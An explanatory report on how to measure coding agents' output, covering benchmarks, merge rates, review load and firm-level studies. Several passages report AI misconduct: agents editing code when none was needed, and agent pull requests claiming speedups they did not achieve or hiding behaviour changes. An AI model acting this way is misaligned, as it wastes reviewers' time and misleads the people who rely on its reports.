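Every SWE-bench task requires a change to the code, but real issue trackers also contain many duplicates and problems that have already been fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an earlier finding that duplicates can make up to 49% of bug reports. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the reference patch to each, and gave agents the original issue. The correct response was to leave the program's code unchanged, although agents could still edit tests and documentation.

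When the fix was already in place, five models still made unnecessary changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases. A resolution rate would not reveal this, because the tests pass whether the agent adds nothing or 50 pointless lines, as long as it doesn't break anything. The study counts any change to the program as a failure, including harmless ones, but even a harmless change takes a reviewer's time.

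Instructions made a big difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the instructions also made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. Some agents edited the code even after finding that the issue was already fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect the cause is training on tasks that nearly always need a patch. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer made no significant difference.

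In 150 other trials, the researchers applied a wrong or incomplete fix by a weaker model, so the agents still needed to change the code. Given only the issue text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of these trials, slightly more often than when the fix was correct. The two sets of tasks aren't identical, but this suggests that the model often couldn't distinguish a working fix from a broken one. The instruction that had worked best before raised its rate of wrongly leaving the code alone to 81.3%. With the same instruction, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6% of trials.

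### Tasks that build on earlier ones

Ordinary benchmarks also give the agent a clean copy of the project for every task, whereas on a real project it has to work with the code it wrote earlier. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-STEPS, a benchmark built from 963 pull requests in six Python projects. They are arranged in 168 chains of 3 to 11, in the order people originally made them.

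They compared three setups. In the isolated setup, the project returns to the human developers' code before each pull request. In the sequential setup, the agent's changes stay in place, the conversation continues from one request to the next, and tests from earlier steps still have to pass. In the third setup, the agent receives all the requests in a single document. The table gives the share of pull requests completed in a smaller set of 15 chains, with 80 pull requests in total.

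| Model | Isolated | Sequential | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.25% | 43.75% | 45.00% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.25% | 48.75% | 37.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.75% | 43.75% | 38.75% |

No model completed more than three of the 15 chains in any version, partly because the probabilities multiply. An agent with a 66% chance of completing each pull request has only about a 13% chance of completing five in a row, even if the attempts are independent.

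Shastry and colleagues attribute the lower sequential scores to the effects of earlier buggy or inefficient code, but their analysis of failures points at least as strongly to confusion about the current task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 45 pull requests in the sequential version, and a second model judged that in 20 of them the agent had worked on an earlier request instead of the current one. In one case, the agent saw old test results for a different feature of pandas, a data analysis library, and rewrote that feature instead of fixing the bug it had just received.

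If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed those 20 pull requests, its sequential score would have been 68.75%, slightly above its isolated score. Starting a new conversation for each pull request might therefore remove much of the gap between the two scores, although some of the 20 attempts would probably have failed for other reasons. In the three projects for which the researchers plotted code complexity, the agents' code also became more complicated than the human developers' code as the chains went on. The added complexity would make later work harder in chains much longer than 11 pull requests.

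### Current benchmarks and what their scores support

Newer benchmarks are meant to correct the faults in both tasks and tests. DeepSWE has 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its designers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Its graders check what the program does rather than how the code is written. In Datacurve's own comparison, the graders passed 0.3% of wrong patches and failed 1.1% of correct ones.

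Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Hidden tests check whether the code works. Other checks run the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, and measure whether the patch changes more than it needs to. A language model assesses style and design against the maintainer's criteria.

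Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to score anything. One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made printing the whole warning through the function a blocker, so the patch scored nothing.

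When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A patch that meets every blocker can still lose points for style, so these scores are not resolution rates. Cognition reports that FrontierCode has far fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but outsiders cannot easily check this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a revised version of the benchmark gives zero to any run in which the model looked up solutions online. Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

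Companies now report a mixture of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, highlighted coding results that included Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal. For its November models, OpenAI reported FrontierCode 2.0. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the cheaper model, Sol, came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. On a benchmark of 150 tasks, half a point is less than one task, so it is weak evidence of which model is better, but the difference in cost is large enough to matter.

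Combined indexes depend less on the faults of any one benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 70 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 67 for GPT-6 Astra on its Coding Agent Index, with each model running in its own company's coding agent. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the same order on Epoch AI's software engineering index, with scores of 167 and 164. The two indexes use unrelated scales, and neither gives a percentage of issues resolved.

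A large difference in resolution rate is good evidence that one agent is better than another at well-described tasks with repeatable tests, if both ran on the same version of the benchmark under the same conditions. With 113 tasks and a score near 70%, the margin of error from the choice of tasks alone is about eight points either way. The margin is smaller when comparing two agents on the same tasks. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% is far too large to be chance. Flawed tests and memorised answers may have contributed, but most of the rise probably reflects better agents.

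Turning a score into a forecast for a particular project is much harder. An agent that scores 80% may resolve a far smaller share of the issues in a company's tracker, where many reports are vague, out of date or impossible to test automatically. It may also do better than its score if someone answers its questions and lets it revise its work. A team can get a more relevant estimate by running the agent on a random sample of its own recent issues, including those that needed no change, and having its maintainers review the results without knowing who wrote them.

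## Pull requests merged and the cost of reviewing them

On a live project, nobody has to guess whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change, because the project records each decision. The merge rate is the share of closed pull requests that ended in a merge:

merge rate = merged / (merged + closed without a merge)

Time to merge is the time between the opening of a pull request and its merge, and analysts usually report the median. The measure covers only merged pull requests, so it can be short even if maintainers merge some changes within an hour and leave the rest open for months.

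### What alters the two figures

Some analysts calculate merge rates over all pull requests, including open ones, and this can reverse a ranking. In the popular projects that Li and colleagues examined in mid-2025, 48.9% of Devin's pull requests had been merged and 48.4% rejected, compared with 38.2% and 32.1% for GitHub Copilot's agent. Devin's merge rate is almost 11 percentage points higher over all pull requests, but Copilot leads by 54.3% to 50.3% over closed ones. Almost 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open, compared with under 3% of Devin's. Qi and colleagues describe how Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, which probably explains part of this difference. A fairer method gives every pull request the same amount of time, for example by counting merges within seven days of opening.

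Time to merge also depends on when the pull request is opened. Copilot's agent opens its pull request before it writes any code, so the figure includes the agent's own work, which took a median of about 13 minutes in the same data. That is a small part of Copilot's median of 17 hours to merge, but it would make a large difference for OpenAI's Codex, whose merged pull requests took a median of 18 minutes.

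Who merges the pull request makes a bigger difference. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under the account of the person running them, who often has permission to merge. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules use bot accounts, so somebody else has to accept the change. Among merged performance fixes in Qi and colleagues' data, the person running the agent had also merged its work in 81% of cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Codex and Claude Code both had merge rates of 73%, against 50% for Copilot and 30% for Devin. Cursor's rate was only 42%, so self-merging doesn't fully explain the differences between agents.

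People who merge their own pull requests may check them very little. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, opened a 19-line Codex fix and merged it four minutes later. The fix was supposed to store some results so that zooming would not recompute them. But the new code never saved the value it later checked, so the program kept recomputing them.

Some projects let software approve changes that meet set conditions, so their merge rates partly reflect those conditions. Automated reviews can also look like human ones in the records. In the crewAI project, 220 of 283 pull requests by agents had a comment from a maintainer's account that opened with a disclosure that a crew of AI agents had written the comment.

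Splitting a change into several pull requests raises the number of merges without adding any work. The new feature in the invented example closes three issues, and its author could submit it as one pull request or as three. Splitting can also raise the merge rate. If a maintainer likes four parts of a large change but rejects it because of the fifth, the author has merged none out of one. If the author had submitted the parts separately, four out of five would have been merged. There is still good reason to split large changes, because small pull requests are easier to review.

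### Finding agents' work

Much of the research on merge rates uses AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built by searching GitHub for the signs that agents leave in account names, branch names and credit lines. Codex accounted for 90% of the pull requests in the first version, so an average over that whole version mostly describes Codex. But in projects with more than 500 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), Devin and Codex had about 2,700 pull requests each. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) reports that the dataset has since grown to 7.7 million pull requests from six agents in its fifth version, which runs to the end of March 2026. The number from Claude Code rose from 1,509 to almost 1.6 million.

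These searches miss many pull requests made with agents. Hua sampled 1,219 merged pull requests whose commits named a Claude model and found that about 22% of the descriptions did not credit Claude, so a search of descriptions would miss them. Searching the commits as well would still miss agents' work when users had removed the credit lines or pasted the code in themselves.

Agent-written pull requests that aren't identified as such usually end up in the human comparison group. Suppose projects merge 80% of people's own pull requests and 50% of agents'. If a fifth of the human group is actually agents' work, also merged at 50%, the human figure falls to 74% and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. The error could also go the other way, because people who submit an agent's code as their own may check it more carefully first. The pull requests identified as agents' would then underestimate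 how often projects accept agent-written code.

### Performance changes by agents and by people

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful large comparison, and covers changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful. The researchers started with 1.6 million pull requests in 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars. They separated strong signs of an agent, such as a known bot account, from weaker ones, such as a branch name. They also removed 12% of the supposedly human performance changes because they showed traces of AI, though they accept that the absence of traces doesn't prove a person wrote the code. Their final sample had 1,130 pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people, submitted up to June 2026 and matched by week of submission.

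Projects merged 54.4% of agents' pull requests and 73.3% of people's. These are shares of all sampled pull requests, including open ones, so they are not directly comparable with merge rates for closed pull requests. The median time to merge was 5 hours for agents' pull requests and 19 hours for people's.

Agents and people used similar techniques. They also offered some support for their claims about equally often (82.3% for agents and 80.6% for people), so it is hard to attribute the gap in merge rates to agents offering evidence less often. Agents relied more on reasoning about the code and less on benchmarks, and only about half of the supported pull requests in each group included a measured result. Peng and colleagues did not match pull requests by project, however, and agents may have sent more of their work to projects that rarely accept it.

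Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all of them Devin's, with 953 by people. All came from the same five projects and from the first half of 2025.

| Step | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Review or comment from another account | 89% | 95% |
| Approval from another account | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
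| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Much of the gap between human and agent merge rates comes from people merging their own unapproved work. If unapproved human pull requests had been merged only 12% of the time, as unapproved agent pull requests were, the overall human rate would have been about 57% and the gap 16 percentage points instead of 39. The rest of the gap exists because agents' pull requests were approved less often.

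An approver's decision may also depend on who submits the change. In crewAI, Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that, according to its description, duplicated results in a prompt. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer opened a pull request to delete the same two lines. A contributor approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it after 14 minutes. Because the changes were the same, the code doesn't explain the different outcomes, though the first pull request may have gone unnoticed.

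### How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

Merge rates also depend on the kind of work each agent receives. In a hypothetical example, agents X and Y each submit 100 pull requests to the same project.

| Task | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 72 of 80 merged (90%) | 19 of 20 merged (95%) |
| New features | 8 of 20 merged (40%) | 40 of 80 merged (50%) |
| All tasks | 80 of 100 merged (80%) | 59 of 100 merged (59%) |

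Agent Y has a higher merge rate on both kinds of task but a much lower rate overall, because most of its work is on new features, which the project merges less often. If each agent had split its work equally between the two kinds, Y would lead by 72.5% to 65%.

In practice, agents receive different mixes of work. In the mid-2025 data, documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests but only 7.8% of those written by people, and projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes. Comparing overall acceptance rates would therefore have overstated how well Codex did.

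Differences between users can have the same effect. Hua compared pull requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026 that named either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scores lower on benchmarks. Pull requests naming the older model were merged more often, at 91.7% compared with 89.2%. Within the same developer and project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gap mostly reflected differences between the people who chose each model.

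### Merged without evidence that the change worked

A merge is weak evidence that a performance fix makes software faster. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi and colleagues studied performance fixes written by agents. Of the 1,105 fixes that had closed by October 2025, 57% were merged. When maintainers rejected a fix, 61% of the discussions contained no reason for the rejection, and only 3% included a request for a measurement.

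The researchers then rebuilt 30 merged fixes and timed the code before and after each one, at three workload sizes. A fix passed if it cut running time by at least 5% on the largest workload and achieved any specific gain claimed for it. Eighteen fixes passed, three helped less than claimed, and nine either made no significant difference or slowed the program down.

Fourteen of the 30 pull requests also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. One replaced a simple scan of a list with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list still to be searched. The binary search was 4.8 times as fast on 600 entries but 9% slower on the four entries in the pull request's test. It also failed to find an entry if a user had added items in descending order, a bug the project later fixed.

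The tests that came with the fixes would have caught few of these problems. Of the 28 fixes whose tests ran on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so those tests could not show that the fix had done anything.

Qi and colleagues chose these 30 fixes because they could rebuild and time them, rather than at random. This favoured small, self-contained fixes, so 9 in 30 may be higher than the usual failure rate. They also tested 23 rejected fixes, of which only six achieved at least half of the claimed gain. That doesn't prove that maintainers are good at spotting bad fixes, because the researchers selected and tested the rejected fixes differently from the first 30.

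The share of agents' earlier pull requests that a project had merged predicted whether it would merge a fix better than the type of problem, the tests or the measurements did. Projects that had merged at most 40% of those earlier pull requests merged 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged more than about 90% merged 84%. This is only a correlation, and for people who merge their own agents' work, it partly reflects their own habits.

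The content of a fix probably still affects whether it is merged. Qi and colleagues showed a Claude model 40 pairs of fixes without the outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was simpler. Some merged fixes may have looked better because their authors had revised them during review, and some of the outcomes may have been in the model's training data. Even so, the result suggests that merging depends partly on the code itself, although not reliably on its speed.

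### Taking a stronger model away

If a merge depends so much on the project and on who submits the change, giving developers a better model may barely change the merge rate. Hua tested this using the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, but three days later a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it from all customers for 19 days. Many users went back to Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

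Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during those first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5 in their pull requests. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the second group's change from the first group's. For example, if the merge rate fell by three points among Fable 5 users when they lost the model and by two points among the others, the estimated effect of the loss would be a one-point drop. The result is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the withdrawal.

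The developers did switch, with Fable 5 appearing in 82.3% of the first group's relevant pull requests before the withdrawal, 0.9% during it and 26.9% afterwards. But the share of pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 points higher when they had access to the model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher. Adjusting for the pull requests that didn't use Fable 5 raises the estimate to 2.7 points, with an interval from 2.6 lower to 8.0 higher.

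Hua also looked at five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. Developers' merge rate fell by 0.9 points after they switched to the newer model (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across a set of six upgrades, the number of pull requests they merged each week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who did not switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). These developers chose when to switch, so this evidence is weaker than a natural experiment, but it points in the same direction.

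The biggest problem is that the merge rate had almost no room to rise. Before Fable 5's release, the first group was already merging 92.7% of its pull requests within seven days, so a perfect model could have added only about seven percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them did 95% of the merging, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from another account. The study therefore mostly measures whether developers accepted their own work.

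Hua tried measures with more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at roughly three quarters and did not change with access to Fable 5, though the interval extended almost six percentage points either way. Automated checks failed about as often after the upgrades as before. These results make a dramatic improvement in routine work less likely.

The sample is also narrow, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. However, pull requests that name the model were merged at close to the same rate as other Claude Code pull requests. During the withdrawal, only about 7% of the first group's pull requests credited Claude at all, and Hua cannot tell which agents, if any, produced the rest.

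Hua's preferred explanation, that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do, is plausible. But the title's claim that better models "did not get more work done" is stronger than the evidence supports. A stronger model could halve the time a change takes, or make a hard change possible, and in either case the change would still count as one merged pull request. The study provides good evidence that an 11-point lead on a benchmark need not produce a visible rise in merge rates.

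### An order to double output

A company that merges many more pull requests must either do more reviewing or review each change less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on one software company's internal records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

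The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The table compares the period before the order with spring 2026.

| Measure | Before the order | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median changed lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
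| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of the developer's colleagues in the same months. They estimate that AI raised output by about 12% at first and by about 1.5 times with heavier use. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't say how much of it AI caused. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so even the figure of 1.5 is uncertain.

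Splitting work into smaller pull requests probably doesn't explain the growth in the number merged. Pull requests got bigger, and the share with ten or fewer changed lines fell from 31% to 22%, though some of the extra length may just be wordier code.

The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

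People reviewed more pull requests after the order than before it. For every 100 pull requests before the order, 89 had a human review and 39 had a written human comment. After 3.1-fold growth there were 310, of which about 211 had a human review and 65 had a written human comment. However, the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, but rapid growth can lower this share even if the proportion of merged changes that are later undone stays the same. A pull request that reverses a January change in March counts toward March's total, which may be much larger than January's. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Neither measure would detect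 code that works today but is hard to maintain.

### Whether review adapted or merging became a weaker check

The company may have adapted sensibly, since automated reviewers can read every change and leave people free to concentrate on those that need judgement. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and were about as likely to be reviewed by a person. The merge rate also fell, so the company had not begun to accept every pull request.

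But the timing and pattern look more like overload. Human review became less common as the number of pull requests grew, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to close in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. The company's overall times improved mainly because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

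The steady share of reversals is too weak as evidence to settle the question. Reversals are rare even where authors merge almost everything themselves. Hua found that 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests in the Fable 5 group, or 0.3%, were undone within 30 days. A company can also reverse a faulty change only after noticing the fault, and developers with agents may find it easier to submit a fix than to undo the change.

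In the popular open-source projects that Li and colleagues studied, 75.3% of human pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 58.2% of agents', which complicates the idea that agents weakened review. Many open-source merges are therefore not evidence that a second person read the code. Agents' pull requests got more attention from both people and bots, but some of the bots were hardly independent. Copilot's own review tool, for example, wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests.

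Human review can still catch faults that automated checks miss. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, some for faults in how the code worked. In the five projects that Qi and colleagues examined, agents' pull requests rarely got merged without approval from another account, so approval was still a real barrier. However, the two identical deletions in crewAI show that approval doesn't always depend on a change's quality.

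At the company studied by He and colleagues, a merge is probably weaker evidence of human scrutiny now than it was in 2024, because fewer merged changes have had any. It is much less clear that the merged code is worse. A rise in merged pull requests over this period therefore combines a change in output with a change in how much scrutiny a merge implies, and the count alone can't separate them.

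The company could test the two explanations by having experienced engineers review a random sample of changes merged before the order and another from 2026. The engineers would count the serious faults in each sample without knowing when a change was merged or whether AI had written it. If the later sample had no more faults per change, review had probably adapted well. If it had many more, the extra merges would have come partly from a lower standard.

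## Finished software and code that lasts

A merged change can wait months for a release, and another developer may rewrite it before anyone uses it. Two large studies from 2026 counted output at several stages before and after the merge, from lines of code to resolved issues or releases. In both, AI raised the early counts much more than the later ones. This could mean that much of the extra code never becomes finished software, although the later counts also have problems.

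### Firms that adopted AI at different times

The first study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), covers 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineers' work. They compared early adopters of AI with firms that adopted later or not at all, before and after each adoption.

This method is difference-in-differences, which Hua also used for merge rates, but here the firms adopted agents at different times. If one firm adopts an agent in January and another in July, the second can serve as a comparison for the first only until July. After that, firms that still have no agent serve as the comparison.

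This works only if the firms would have changed by similar amounts without AI. If a firm buys agents because it is about to start a big project, the extra work will look like an effect of the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm buys agents depends largely on how long it takes to finish security checks, legal approval and trials, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, though a firm that approves new tools quickly may also be better run in other ways.

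After firms adopted agents, lines added rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants, which mainly suggest code, had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5% on the same measures, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. These are averages for whole firms. In earlier work, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business licence for Copilot or Cursor, and averages based on such a rule include engineers who rarely open the tool.

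The study measures finished work using records from Jira, a program in which companies list and assign tasks. A Jira issue counts as resolved once the code is running in the live product. An epic is a group of issues that together make up a project or feature. The numbers of resolved issues and epics both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant.

A large effect can fail to reach statistical significance when the data are noisy, so the upper bound is more informative. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. A firm that used to resolve 1,000 issues a month might now resolve 1,000 or 1,100, but probably not 1,200. Even if resolved issues rose by the full 12%, with 30% more lines of code, each resolved issue would take about 16% more lines than before.

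Issues might also have become bigger, in which case the same number would represent more work. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. This makes a large shift in issue size less likely, but the predictions are based only on what the records reflect, so they may stay the same even if engineers now do the same task more thoroughly.

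A firm could also resolve the same number of issues with fewer people. The study found no significant change in the number of engineers, but it could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If a firm had 10% fewer engineers and resolved as many issues as before, each engineer would resolve 11% more.

The evidence on code review helps explain what happened to the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The longer reviews and extra revisions suggest that agents made more work for the people checking the code. The increase in comments would be weak evidence on its own, because automated reviewers can write any number of them.

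### Individual developers, from lines to releases

The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many developers in the same year may have been using AI without leaving any public sign of it.

The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. A supervised agent works alongside the developer, and an autonomous agent takes a task and returns a pull request.

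| Weekly count | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files edited | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

The study's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases come from the last column. Each is a sum of separate estimates, and the autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022. "Projects" means repositories to which a developer committed that week, so unfinished experiments also count.

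Developers tend to be busy when they pick up a new tool, which could make any tool look effective. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, raised them by about 23%. Some of the measured gain from agents may therefore reflect busy periods, but supervised agents' effect on commits is more than four times as large as Docker's.

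The figures for commits and releases also describe different people. Demirer and colleagues measured each change relative to a developer's own past, so the release figure had to leave out anyone whose projects had published no release in the weeks before adoption. For supervised agents, this reduced the sample from about 121,000 developers to about 14,000. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the quarter of developers who had been least active before adoption, but by 62% among the most active quarter. If people with recent releases are mostly active developers, the 20% rise in releases may be more fairly compared with a rise in commits closer to 62% than to 109%. The gap would still be large, and Demirer and colleagues report that the effects still shrink towards the later stages after adjusting for earlier activity.

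### An elasticity of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as checking code or deciding what to include. If output at one stage grows by a factor of A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

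Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between one stage's output and human effort at the next. Models that infer productivity from lines of code also use an elasticity of substitution, but between different inputs. θ measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier stage's output. For small changes, 1% more of that output produces θ% more output from the next stage.

The researchers chose θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3, because these values best fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Autocomplete raised lines by 228%, so A is 3.28 at the first step, and the formula gives a 54% rise in files. Using 1.54 as the next A gives a 30% rise in commits, and so on.

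| Stage | Rise in the model | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Repositories | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

At an elasticity of 0.25, code and human effort are strong complements, so neither can easily replace the other. With these values, even unlimited output at one stage could raise output at the next by only 59%, because people would still have to do their part of the work.

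The model fits well, but the researchers had two numbers to adjust and only five results to match. They also assumed that both numbers are the same at every stage, and they describe the model as highly stylised. It fits much worse for agents. Given how much supervised agents raised lines of code, it predicts far smaller rises in files, commits and pull requests than the study measured, probably because agents help at those stages directly. The estimate of 0.25 is a reasonable summary of how autocomplete's effect faded in 2022, but a poor basis for predicting what agents can do once they also review code and prepare releases.

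### More apps, but no more use

Releases show that developers have published something, but not that anyone wants it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at new apps. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps recovered modestly after a long decline.

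The researchers then totaled the use of each month's new apps over their first three months, counting ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. The totals did not rise on any of the three stores. The share of new apps on Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users, and they rule out that people are switching to new apps that suit them better. The second claim seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more new apps reach that level than before. Total use could stay flat because people have limited time for apps, even if some have found a better one. The totals also leave out improvements to existing apps, where many professional developers do most of their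 work.

### Other reasons the later counts rose less

Delay may explain some of the gap. In the GitHub study, the effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, so the average for weeks 21 to 30 may be lower than the eventual effect. Many firms in the Jellyfish data had used agents for less than a year when the data ended, and a large project can take more than a year. Delay is a weaker explanation for individual Jira issues, which teams often finish within days or weeks.

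Developers with agents may also save their work in smaller pieces, which would raise the number of commits but not the number of releases. Demirer and colleagues answer that the average number of lines per commit did not fall. That is some evidence against this explanation, but if agents write longer code, a commit could contain more lines and do less. Changes in commit size cannot explain the results for firms, however, because lines added also rose much faster than resolved issues.

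People may also change what they record as an issue. An engineer who once filed an issue for a two-hour fix may now have an agent do it in five minutes and never file one. The firm would then finish more work than Jira shows. Release counts can also miss extra work, because many projects publish on a fixed schedule. A project that releases monthly will still have 12 releases a year if it doubles the number of new features in each. The GitHub study counts how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release in a given week, so it would also miss an increase from one release a week to three in the same project.

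Software may improve without raising any of these counts. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may be using the time they save to test software or clean up old code, and that firms may be limiting agents to low-risk maintenance. Jellyfish sells tools to companies that are adopting AI, so it has an interest in optimistic explanations, but these are reasonable. Neither study directly measures whether the finished software became more reliable.

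The tools in both studies are also now old. The GitHub study covers agents that developers adopted between February and December 2025, with results up to March 2026. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autonomous agents already had a larger effect on pull requests than on commits, which suggests that AI had begun to help with later stages.

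Up to early 2026, finished work very probably grew by a much smaller percentage than code did. Two datasets with different kinds of developers and different definitions of finished work both show this. It is less certain that most of the additional code was wasted, because some of it may have improved software in ways that neither study measures.

### How long merged code lasts

Other studies examine what happens to code after it is merged. They mostly use the following measures, each of which can get worse for a harmless reason.

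| Measure | Definition | Harmless reason for a worse figure |
|---|---|---|
| Line survival | Share of added lines that are still unchanged after a set time | Someone renames a function |
| Churn | Share of code that developers rewrite soon after writing it | A new feature builds on recent code |
| Revert rate | Share of merged changes that a later change undoes | The company drops a feature that worked |
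| Static-analysis warnings | Likely faults and bad style that a program finds by reading code without running it | The project turns on stricter rules |
| Cognitive complexity | A score for how hard code is to follow | The program has to handle more cases |

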